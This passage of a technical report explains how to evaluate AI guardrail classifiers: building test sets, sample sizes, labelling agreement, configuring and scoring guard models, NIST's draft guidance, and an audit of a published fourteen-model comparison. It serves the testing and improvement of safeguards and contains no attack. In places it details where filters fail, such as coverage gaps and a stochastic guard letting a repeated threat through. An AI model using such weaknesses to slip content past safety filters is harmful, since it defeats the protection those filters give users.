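No guardrail scored best in every area. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had the highest score in finance, 90.4, but scored only 63.8 on code. Llama Guard improved on social media from version 2 to version 4, but its score on EU AI Act rules fell from 47.8 to 5.3 and its recall on them fell from 53.4% to 3.8%. A developer who upgraded for the better social media score could have lost nearly all coverage of the EU rules without noticing.

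These products score low partly because they enforce other policies. Llama Guard 4's list of hazards has no category for social scoring, which the EU AI Act bans, and none of the Azure filter's four categories covers insider trading. The low scores are good evidence against using these products, as shipped, for such rules, but poor evidence of how well the products enforce their own policies.

Readers also need a baseline to interpret the scores. Kang and colleagues describe the benchmark as balanced between safe and unsafe content. On a balanced set, a filter that flags every item has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 66.7. The best EU AI Act score among all 19 guardrails, Granite Guardian's 67.9, is only 1.2 points higher.

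The same arithmetic undermines one of the team's conclusions. They report that Llama Guard 3 has a higher average F1 with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than with eight billion, 0.485 against 0.423, and conclude that size alone does not guarantee better moderation. The smaller model's results look like guesswork, though the conclusion may still be true in general. A filter that flagged 44.1% of a balanced set at random would have a recall of about 44.1% and an F1 of about 0.469. On messaging, the smaller model had a recall of 44.1% and an F1 of 0.467, and its results in the other domains follow the same pattern.

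### How far to trust generated text

LLMs wrote the GuardSet-X items, and real users write differently. In finance, for example, the team told the model to make each request as detailed and long as possible, but a real fraudster might type one line. The finance and law conversations also leave out every request the answering LLM refused, so obviously harmful requests are probably rarer there than in real use.

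Generated items may also contain accidental clues. In finance and law, an LLM reworded each harmful request to sound beneficial, for instance by adding that it was good for society, but the harmless requests were not reworded. A guardrail trained on such data could score well by flagging claims of benefit instead of detecting harm. Evaluators who generate items should apply the same rewording to harmful and harmless requests.

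Generated items can also be mislabeled, because each item's label comes from the instruction that produced it, which the model may not have followed. A twin can still be harmful after its rewrite, and removing the alarming wording from a harmful request can make it harmless. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that also starts from written policies, checked its labels against human judgment. For each language, the team sampled 20 items of each of four types and had ten people judge whether each item broke the relevant rule. Individual judgments matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time on average. The rate was 88.1% for the simplest queries and 72.6% for LLM responses.

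GuardSet-X also has gaps in coverage. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. Some of the team, including Bo Li, work at Virtue AI, a guardrail vendor that helped fund the research. None of the 19 guardrails is a Virtue AI product, but a vendor still gains when its rivals look weak. The team has published the data and code, so a sceptical reader can rerun the tests.

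An evaluator with their own policy will probably find the method more useful than the finished dataset. The publisher could give an LLM the violence rules and ask for messages in the voice of a 14-year-old, then have people remove the unconvincing ones and check the labels on the rest.

### Sampling real traffic

A random sample of real messages involves no such pretence, but finding harmful ones this way takes a lot of labelling. If one pupil message in 1,000 breaks the violence rules, the publisher would have to label about 59,000 messages to find 59 that do.

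Labelling only the traffic that a keyword search or an existing filter picks out saves work, but it leaves out harmful messages that the search method can't recognise. Recall measured on the resulting set is therefore too high, especially for guardrails that resemble the search method. Using several unrelated methods reduces the problem, and labelling a random sample of the messages that none of them picked out gives some idea of what they missed.

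Traffic also raises privacy questions, particularly when the writers are children, and a product that has not launched has no traffic to sample. The publisher could ask pupils in a pilot scheme to contribute messages, with consent and with names removed.

Real traffic is most useful for the harmless half of the test, because ordinary messages are plentiful and quick to label. The publisher might take most of the harmless messages from the pilot and have people or LLMs write most of the harmful ones using the rules. It should also include some generated harmless messages and every real harmful message it can find. It should then compare results by source, since a filter may do worse on real threats than on generated ones.

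### Choosing the harmless items

If the harmless items in a test set are all ordinary messages, a crude filter can look precise, such as one that blocks every mention of the First World War. The test set therefore also needs harmless items that use the same vocabulary as the harmful ones.

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues designed to catch this behaviour, contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). The safe prompts use alarming words innocently, as in a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Such sets tend to be small because people wrote and labelled them by hand. Kang and colleagues produced similar prompts in bulk for their regulation domain by telling an LLM to write lawful requests that use words such as "fraud", "suicide" and "extremist".

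Harmless items need to be labelled as carefully as harmful ones, since a threat mislabelled as harmless turns a correct flag into a false positive. False positive rates also need to be reported separately for each type of harmless item. Suppose a filter flags 1% of ordinary messages and 30% of harmless messages that contain alarming words. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a false positive rate of 15.5%, which matches neither group's rate and would badly overstate false alarms on ordinary traffic. Only the ordinary messages should count towards the publisher's 2% ceiling.

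### Deciding on the labels

Experts are the best judges of specialised harms, such as bad medical advice, but they are expensive and also disagree with each other. Crowd workers are cheaper and more numerous, but *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports two problems with them from its study of posts about US elections. Some workers marked everything true or everything false until the researchers tightened the entry requirements, and workers' demographics measurably affected how they applied the labels.

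The cheapest way to label test data is to use another classifier's scores. RealToxicityPrompts, one of the four datasets that Harsh and colleagues pooled to compare fourteen guard models, is labeled this way, and GuardBench excluded it for that reason. A guardrail tested against such labels is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the classifier.

LLMs now do much of the labelling. They are more flexible than older classifiers, but their labels depend on which LLM the evaluator picks. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared LLM annotators on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and each pair gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items.

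Whoever does the labelling, at least two annotators should work on the same sample independently so that the evaluator can measure agreement. The raw percentage is easy to misread when one label dominates. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 messages as harmful and agree on 5 of them. They also agree on 85 harmless messages, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who marked 10% of messages at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

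κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be much lower than the percentage of items on which two raters agree. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of LLMs as mental health counsellors, compares an LLM's verdicts with those of two domain experts. The LLM agreed with one expert on 86.8% of items, but kappa was 0.33.

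Evaluators should also measure agreement for each category. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a kappa of 0.71 between human annotators and an LLM on harmful instructions, 0.61 on political manipulation and 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. A low kappa often means the rules are unclear. The evaluator should then rewrite the rules, because adding annotators won't help much.

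Annotators can also apply the same rules more or less strictly. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an LLM each labelled 1,050 prompts together with their responses. One person marked 161 exchanges as harmful, the other 103, and the LLM 163.

The same study shows that prompt labels can differ greatly from reply labels. In its full set of 41,944 exchanges, 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but the LLM judge labeled only 1,535 exchanges (3.7%) harmful, largely because models had answered malicious prompts safely.

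Annotators should decide before they see anyone else's label. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image guardrails, reports that people who saw the benchmark's answers judged 95% of them reasonable, but people who answered without seeing them matched them only 88% to 90% of the time. Some of the gap may come from honest mistakes by the second group, and some from people's tendency to accept an answer they are shown.

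For the violence criterion, the publisher could have two people label each message without seeing the other's label, send disagreements to a third, and add a ruling to the written rules whenever the same dispute comes up twice. Messages the annotators still disagree on belong in a separate group with its own results.

Label errors do the most harm in tests that are deliberately difficult. Evaluators often build these by keeping only the items that existing models get wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a filter judges 90% of all items correctly. It fails on 97 of the 970 correctly labelled items, and it appears to fail on 27 of the 30 mislabelled ones because its correct verdicts don't match the labels. Keeping only these 124 items raises the share of label errors from 3% to 22%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents the effect in image recognition. After removing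 2,280 images with debatable labels from one hard test set, its creators still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

### How many items each category needs

The required number of items depends on the limit in the criterion and on how many errors the evaluator will allow. With no errors allowed, the binomial formula from the publisher's criterion reduces to r^n, the probability that a filter with true recall r catches n harmful items in a row. A claim of at least 95% recall with 95% confidence then requires:

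0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The evaluator therefore needs 59 harmful items and no misses. For 99% recall, the same calculation with 0.99 gives 299. For a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, the filter has to pass every harmless item, and a filter right at the limit passes each one with probability 0.999, which gives 2,995. If the evaluator allows some errors, the full formula gives larger numbers:

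| Errors allowed | Harmful items for recall of at least 95% | Harmful items for recall of at least 99% | Harmless items for a false positive rate of at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

These numbers apply to each category separately, and large benchmarks often fall short of them. The law part of GuardSet-X has 2,000 single requests, half of them harmful, across 75 risk categories, or about 13 harmful requests per category. Among the 32,460 items that Mo and colleagues collected, only 70 have child abuse as their sole category. A filter that caught all 70 would support a claim of at least about 95.8% recall, but a single miss would lower that figure to below 95%.

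The smallest test, which has 59 items and allows no misses, is the most likely to fail a good filter. A filter with a true recall of 99% passes it only 55% of the time. The same filter passes a 181-item test that allows four misses 96% of the time, and that test supports the same 95% claim. The difference grows with the number of categories. If the filter has 99% recall in each of 14 categories, its chance of passing all 14 tests is about 1 in 4,000 with 59 items each and roughly 60% with 181. The extra 122 items per category are therefore usually worth adding.

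Rewordings of one threat are not independent items, so they count for less. A standard approximation for the effective number of items is

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of versions of each idea and ρ is the correlation between a filter's results on them. With 100 items made from ten ideas and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18. GuardSet-X has several examples for each rule, so its effective sample is probably smaller than its item count suggests.

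The labels also need an error rate lower than the miss rate the test allows. If 15 of 299 messages labeled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect filter lets those 15 through, so its measured recall is 95% and it fails a 99% criterion. Adding more messages with the same share of wrong labels would not help, so the publisher would do better to spend the money on rechecking its existing labels.

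## Running and scoring the guardrails on equal terms

Once the test set is ready, the evaluator runs every candidate guardrail on it. A guardrail can score worse than the others for reasons unrelated to detecting harm, such as running with the wrong prompt. The evaluator therefore settles each guardrail's configuration before scoring anything, and records it.

### Fixing the configuration

The record of each run starts with the guardrail's exact version. Vendors can change a hosted service without changing its name, so it's best to run all the hosted services within a few days and repeat a small sample at the end to check whether any verdicts have changed. Downloaded models vary too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially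 different capabilities. For example, one may have stored the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

The prompt template is the fixed text around each message that specifies what a guard model should judge and how it should answer. Giving every guard model the same template is unfair because developers train each model on a particular template, and even small departures from it can change verdicts. Each guardrail should get its own developer's template, while the message and any earlier conversation stay the same for all of them.

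Someone also has to read a sample of the raw outputs. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, tested whether LLMs steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual checks found prompt-template failures that the automated scoring had missed.

A fair comparison needs results at both the default thresholds and a matched false positive rate. Default thresholds show what a customer gets without changing any settings, but they can put two guardrails at very different operating points. Suppose guardrail A catches 80% of harmful messages with a false positive rate of 5%, and guardrail B catches 88% with a false positive rate of 12%. Neither is clearly better. If raising B's threshold lowers its false positive rate to 5% and its recall to 76%, A is the better detector at that rate. When one guardrail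 returns only a verdict, the evaluator can adjust the others' thresholds to match its false positive rate. Choosing a threshold for a particular product is a separate decision that depends on how serious each kind of error is.

Guard models that are LLMs sometimes return something that is neither "safe" nor "unsafe". They may run out of space while reasoning, or answer the user's question instead of classifying it. The rule for these outputs can change the scores a great deal. Suppose a guardrail flags 80 of 100 harmful messages, passes 10 and returns unreadable output for 10. Of 900 harmless messages, it flags 45, passes 765 and returns unreadable output for 90:

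| Rule for unreadable outputs | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passed | 80% | 5% |
| Count them as flagged | 90% | 15% |
| Leave them out | 88.9% | 5.6% |

Leaving out unreadable outputs gives the best pair of scores, but no real system could achieve them, because software has to do something with every message. Unreadable outputs should be scored by what the production software will do with them. If it lets a message through when the guardrail's answer makes no sense, the output counts as a pass. The report should also give the share of unreadable outputs, since a better parser or a longer output limit might fix most of them.

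Evaluators often adjust templates and thresholds after seeing early results, and they need separate data for this. The network calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though it adds that the absolute sizes matter more than the percentages. In a guardrail test, the criterion determines the size of the final set. The publisher needs 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages for its violence criterion, so it would reserve those first and tune on the rest. It should also put about the same effort into tuning each candidate, because if it tuned one filter for a week and its rival for an hour, that difference would decide the result.

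### One run as shipped, one with the test's policy

A guardrail can miss a harmful message because its policy doesn't forbid the content, or because it fails to recognise content that its policy does forbid. A single score doesn't show which of these problems caused the misses. The developer can fix the first by changing the policy, if the guardrail accepts a new one, but the second may require a different guardrail.

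Two runs usually can. In one, the guardrail uses the policy and threshold it ships with. In the other, the evaluator supplies the test's own rules, worded identically for every guardrail and placed where its developer's template expects a policy. Here are results for an invented guardrail whose false positive rate is about 2% in both runs:

| Category | Recall as shipped | Recall with the test's policy | Likely explanation |
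|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 92% | 93% | The guardrail covers the category and detects it well |
| Illegal activity | 22% | 88% | The shipped policy leaves out most of the category |
| Self-harm | 55% | 58% | Poor detection, or the guardrail ignores the new policy |
| Hate | 90% | 71% | The new wording is narrower or confuses the guardrail |

The false positive rate matters here because a new policy can make a guardrail flag more of everything. If recall on illegal activity had risen to 88% while the false positive rate rose from 2% to 40%, the new policy would have made the guardrail more likely to flag any content, without necessarily improving its coverage.

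The evaluator can do more to separate the two possible explanations for the self-harm row. If the vendor's own list includes self-harm, the 55% suggests weak detection. To test whether the guardrail uses a supplied policy at all, the evaluator can give it one that permits something the guardrail normally flags, such as profanity. If it still flags profanity, it is probably following its training instead of the policy.

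Some guardrails don't fit this design. OpenAI's moderation service has fixed categories, so it gets only the first run. The evaluator can still estimate how well it detects violations by scoring it separately on the messages that both its policy and the test's rules forbid. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard ships without a policy, so it has no default to test.

The second run favours products with adjustable policies, and vendors might object to this, but a customer who plans to write a policy would favour those products too. The first run is more useful to a customer who will install the product and keep the default settings.

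### Turning outputs into labels

The test set labels each message harmful or harmless, but guardrails return categories, severity levels, scores or a middle label such as Qwen Guard's "controversial". A label mapping is a rule that converts these outputs into the test set's labels. Often several mappings are reasonable, and the choice can change which guardrail scores highest.

Suppose guardrail A returns only "safe" or "unsafe", and guardrail B also has a middle label. On 200 harmful and 800 harmless messages, they score as follows:

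| Guardrail and mapping | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 5% | 0.83 |
| B, middle label counts as harmful | 93% | 10% | 0.80 |
| B, middle label counts as harmless | 80% | 1% | 0.87 |

Under the stricter mapping, B has the higher recall and A has the higher F1. The looser mapping reverses both rankings. An evaluator could therefore make either guardrail look better by publishing only one of B's rows, without changing any verdicts.

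Whether a flag in the wrong category counts as a catch depends on what the flag triggers. For example, a filter might flag a pupil's threat against a classmate as harassment instead of violence. If every flag leads to a block, the filter has caught the violence, because the threat never reaches the LLM. If violence flags go to a safeguarding officer and harassment flags produce an automatic warning, the filter has missed it. An evaluator may ignore a guardrail's profanity flags when the test's policy allows profanity, but only if the customer can switch that category off, because otherwise users will still get those false alarms.

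A mapping is defensible if someone could deploy the guardrail that way and the evaluator chose it without looking at the scores. When the evaluator knows what the customer will do with each output, often only one mapping is defensible. A public comparison has no single customer, so it should give the ranking under every defensible mapping. Readers can rely on the ranking if it is the same under all of them; otherwise, they need to know which mapping matches their own product.

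### Testing what users will actually get

A carefully configured test may still run on a different system from the one people use. Suppose a tester questions a chatbot partly through its developer interface and finds that a third of the answers are wrong. The vendor says some safeguards may have been inactive on that interface, and the tester replies that the web interface gave comparable results.

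The tester's answer weakens the vendor's explanation but doesn't rule it out. Two interfaces with similar error rates can still fail on different questions, and they may have run different safeguards. A more convincing check would be to put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and compare the answers one by one.

The problem is worse for guardrail evaluators, because the guardrail they want to test may be switched off. The network advises recording whether safeguards were on or off, and why. It's safer to confirm this than to trust the settings, because an agent's guardrail can silently replace the model's, as in Microsoft's example. To confirm it, the evaluator can send a few messages that should obviously trigger each check, using the same route as users' messages, then look in the logs for the check's verdict. A blocked message alone doesn't show that the check ran, because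 the LLM might have refused it.

Testing the bare guard model is still worthwhile because it's cheaper and shows which component failed. But the final score should come from the production route, with the same interface, settings and surrounding software, or at least from a sample large enough to show that results from the two routes agree.

### NIST's draft on running benchmarks

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers much of this. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. There seems to be no final version yet. The network's July 2026 guidance still links to the draft, and as of early December the news page of NIST's AI standards centre lists no final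 version, though it also omits the January draft.

The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's main recommendations. Evaluators should document what they want to measure and how they will use the results, keep results comparable across models, and make the test resemble real use. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. For a guardrail, a claim such as "blocks 94% of harmful content" would need to name the version, policy, threshold and population of messages.

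NIST wrote the draft mainly for tests of what models can do, in which an evaluator may try many prompts until one brings out a model's best performance. A guardrail tuned this way will look more protective than it is, unless the customer deploys it with the same prompt. According to the network, scoring rules should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ when the aim is to see what each model can do.

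In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that accuracy from a single run isn't enough. They tested 14 AI models as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. The same agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with reworded prompts and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the average.

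Their evidence concerns agents, and it applies better to some guardrails than to others. A classifier that compares a score with a threshold gives nearly the same verdict every time, so running it five times would mostly waste money. A guard model that reasons before it answers may give different verdicts on the same message. If it misses a given threat at random on 10% of attempts, a user who sends that threat ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9^10). Running 100 messages five times each is a cheap way to find out whether a guardrail's verdicts vary.

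NFHA and 17 other organisations object that the draft gives too little guidance on discrimination. They want evaluators in areas such as housing, lending and education to report results separately for groups that civil rights law protects. Separate results would be useful for guardrails too, since a filter with a 2% false positive rate overall could flag 8% of harmless messages in one dialect. This would require a larger test, because each group needs enough messages of its own.

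The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate kind of evaluation and to address tests used for certification, since insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results. Guardrail evaluators would benefit from these additions. The network's guidance builds on NIST's draft but excludes safeguard testing, so neither document gives evaluators a complete procedure.

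### How much of a score is chance

A filter that catches 181 of 200 harmful messages would probably get a somewhat different score on another 200. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the filter's true recall. The simplest formula, for a measured rate p on n items, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

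which gives 86.4% to 94.6% here. The formula breaks down near 100%. For a filter that catches 59 out of 59, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the test had removed all doubt. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 93.9% to 100% for that filter and 85.6% to 93.8% for the one that caught 181 of 200.

These intervals allow for error in both directions, while the publisher's recall-floor test checks only whether recall is too low, so the two can give slightly different results. For example, a filter with 12 misses in 200 passes the publisher's test, although its Wilson interval starts at 89.8%.

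An interval also depends on what the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by NIST as AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in it. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, one run is enough to measure its benchmark accuracy exactly, and the only remaining uncertainty is how it performs on other messages. Two filters can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar messages.

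Guardrail buyers nearly always care about generalized accuracy, because their users won't send the exact messages in the test. But generalized accuracy covers only messages like those in the test. If an LLM wrote all the harmful test messages, the interval around the accuracy estimate applies to threats written by LLMs, and no formula can extend it to threats written by pupils.

Keller and colleagues also show what evaluators can gain from generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models common in other fields. A simple version for guardrails would be

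ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability of the guardrail − difficulty of the item

where P is the probability of a correct verdict. A guardrail with ability 2 has an 88% chance of judging an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The model treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. On results from 22 LLMs and three benchmarks, this approach gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, often with narrower intervals.

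The model also separates differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of LLMs averaged about 83%. On one set, built around simple tables, the LLMs were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their performance varied more from question to question. The difficulty estimates can also help evaluators find labeling errors. If every guardrail gets the same message wrong, the evaluator should check that message's label.

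The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed. Evaluators can check some of these against the data. With three guardrails and 200 messages, simple intervals are easier to explain and probably good enough. A mixed model is more worthwhile with many guardrails, repeated runs or clusters of related messages.

### Comparing two guardrails on the same items

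When two guardrails judge the same messages, most of the messages say nothing about which is better, because both get them right or both get them wrong. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. Suppose guardrails A and B judge 1,000 messages and disagree on 60:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 90 |

A is right on 89% of the messages and B on 87%. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and A would win about 30 of the 60. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 only 1.3% of the time. The usual approximation divides the squared difference by the number of disagreements:

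(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

This is above 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. The evaluator should also report the size of the difference, which is 2 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.5. A's advantage is therefore probably real but may be small.

Separate intervals would have hidden the difference between A and B. The Wilson interval for accuracy is 86.9% to 90.8% for A and 84.8% to 88.9% for B. Both intervals include the luck of drawing easy or hard messages, which affected both guardrails alike, so a reader could wrongly conclude from their overlap that the test found no difference.

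The result still doesn't make A the better filter. Suppose 200 of the messages are harmful, all 40 of A's wins are harmless messages that B flagged, and all 20 of B's wins are harmful messages that A missed. Then B's recall is 10 points higher and A's false positive rate is 5 points lower. A leads in accuracy largely because the test has four times as many harmless messages as harmful ones. The evaluator should therefore run McNemar's test separately on the harmful and the harmless messages.

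Rewordings count for less here too. If 15 of A's 40 wins are versions of one joke that B always flags, they are closer to one win than to 15. Comparing many guardrails also risks false discoveries. Fourteen guardrails make 91 pairs, and even if all fourteen were equally good, we would expect four or five pairs to differ at the 5% level. A simple precaution is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons, which for 91 pairs gives a threshold of about 0.05%. By that standard, the 40-to-20 split would not count as a difference.

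## Auditing a published comparison of fourteen guard models

Evaluators can use a published comparison instead of running the same test again, provided that its scores are reliable. Harsh and colleagues compared fourteen downloadable guard models on 79,331 prompts in a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They recommend Alibaba's Qwen Guard, which had the highest recall. Their tables are detailed enough for a reader to check much of the work without running a model, and these checks change several of the conclusions.

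### What the study did and found

The team pooled four public datasets and kept the items that fit any of eight categories: violence, hate speech, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation.

| Dataset | Contents | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Sentences from web pages, each cut in half | 31,583 | 35,938 |
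| BeaverTails | Provocative questions with a chatbot's answers | 11,553 | 0 |
| StrongREJECT | Requests that a chatbot should refuse | 154 | 0 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests used to attack chatbots | 103 | 0 |
| Total | | 43,393 | 35,938 |

Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, caught 84.0% of the harmful items. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard came second with 77.3% and WildGuard third with 73.8%. Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), two of the largest models, caught only 33.3% and 24.9%. Across all fourteen models, the correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was 0.21, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models (p = 0.48).

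Average recall ranged from 78% on suicide and self-harm to 43% on threats. MD-Judge was best on violence, self-harm and health misinformation, and Qwen Guard was best on hate speech, sexual content and threats. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier that ranked eighth overall, was best on harassment and profanity.

Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider a missed harmful prompt more dangerous than a false alarm. They argue that a filter catching only a quarter of harmful content is inadequate, however high its precision. Ranking by recall is reasonable if the labels are right and the false alarms are tolerable, so an auditor needs to check both.

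### The eight "NIST" categories

The abstract describes the benchmark as spanning "8 NIST AI Risk Framework safety categories". NIST has no such list. In their methods section, Harsh and colleagues write that they defined the eight themselves, as subdivisions of "safety", which they present as one of seven NIST risk categories. Those seven appear to be a loose version of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the 2023 framework, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reproduces:

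| "Risk categories" in the study | Characteristics in NIST's text |
|---|---|
| Safety | Safe |
| Security | Secure and resilient |
| Accountability; transparency | Accountable and transparent (a single characteristic) |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Uncertainty | None |
| None | Valid and reliable |
| None | Explainable and interpretable |

The framework does contain "categories", but NIST uses that word for the subdivisions of its four functions, such as Govern and Measure.

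Because of this mismatch, the team removed BeaverTails' questions about terrorism and weapons as "security" items but kept profanity under "safety". NIST defines safety in terms of danger to life, health, property and the environment, which fits terrorism much better than profanity. It discusses security in terms of attacks on the AI system itself, such as tampering with training data. NIST's Generative AI Profile, which does describe harmful content, would have been a better starting point, but the study doesn't cite it.

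The results show how well the guard models detect the eight categories on the team's own list. Evaluators may choose their own categories, and these are sensible things for a filter to look for, but a vendor who cited the results as performance against NIST categories would be misleading its customers.

### Labels for whole sentences, prompts of half a sentence

RealToxicityPrompts supplies every harmless item and 73% of the harmful ones, so its labels largely determine the ranking. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the dataset to test whether language models would continue a sentence with toxic text. They took sentences from web pages, cut each one in half, and called the first half the prompt and the second the continuation. They scored both halves with Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier from Google. Perspective defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful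 or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of the two halves on each of seven dimensions, such as insult and threat. They labelled an item harmful if the highest of those averages was above 0.5. But they tested the guard models on prompts only, so the label can depend on text that the models never saw. Two invented items show what can go wrong:

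| Score of first half | Score of second half | Average | Label | Correct verdict on the first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | Harmful | Harmless |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Harmless | Harmful |

A guard model that judges both prompts correctly is marked wrong on both. Such items are probably common, because Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity is usually confined to one half of a sentence. They counted 21,744 prompts in the entire dataset that were toxic on their own, but the study labels 31,583 harmful. More than 9,000 of the "harmful" prompts must therefore have a toxicity score below 0.5, although some may score higher on another dimension, such as profanity.

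Many items also score close to the cut-off. The team's published counts for other cut-offs show that 37,513 of the 67,521 RealToxicityPrompts items (56%) score between 0.4 and 0.6, so a small change in the scores could flip many of these items' labels. Google does change the classifier. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Google doesn't announce every update, and that researchers have reached biased conclusions by mixing old and new scores.

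The Perspective classifier also makes mistakes. Three of the dataset's creators judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with it on 88% of them. They also cite research showing that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English.

Labels from a toxicity classifier also favour guardrails that resemble such a classifier. EthicalEye caught 71% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts, the third-best result, but only 7% of those from HarmBench. Llama Guard 4 caught 22% and 92%, respectively. It caught only 12% of the items labelled as profanity, which its policy does not cover.

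Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is a design choice and defend it by reporting that the rankings are stable between 0.3 and 0.7 and that F1 peaks at 0.5. Their results only partly support this. The top three models keep their places, with a tie for second at 0.7, but PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier, drops from fourth at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7. F1 peaks at 0.4 for each of the top five models. Even a peak at 0.5 would be a weak reason to choose that cut-off, because labels should come from a definition of harm, not from the scores of the models under test.

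### BeaverTails and the smallest category

BeaverTails has a related problem. Its annotators judged each question together with its answer, because a good answer can neutralise a risky question (Ji, Liu and colleagues, *BeaverTails*, 2023). A pair can therefore be labelled harmful mainly because of the answer, which the guard models did not see. The problem is probably smaller than in RealToxicityPrompts, because people wrote the questions to provoke harmful replies.

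Harsh and colleagues say their comparison has no harmless items from BeaverTails because the dataset is exclusively adversarial or harmful, but Ji and colleagues labelled 42.68% of the question-answer pairs in its smaller release safe. Those pairs could have provided a second source of harmless items, but only after relabelling, because some combine a harmful question with a safe answer.

The smaller release also repeats questions, so its 30,207 pairs contain only 7,774 different ones, most with three answers each. The study started from 27,186 pairs, which suggests it used this release. If so, at least 3,779 of the 11,553 prompts it kept are repeats, which add little evidence.

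Repeated questions matter most for suicide and self-harm, which has only 173 items, all from BeaverTails. Qwen Guard missed four of them and MD-Judge missed one. By the sample-size calculation, 173 independent items would support a claim of 95% recall if a model missed no more than three, so MD-Judge would qualify and Qwen Guard would not. But if most questions appear three times, the 173 items may contain only about 60 different questions, and the difference between the two models could come from just one or two of them.

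The published category sizes don't resolve this. They add up to 78,380, although the study has only 43,393 harmful items. The team may have counted harmless items too, or put some items in several categories.

### Recovering the false positive rates

The study's tables omit the false positive rate, but readers can work it out from another measure, ROC-AUC. This is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. A guard model that answers only yes or no has a single operating point, and the area is then the average of recall and specificity, the share of harmless items that the model passes:

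AUC = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

so

false positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × AUC

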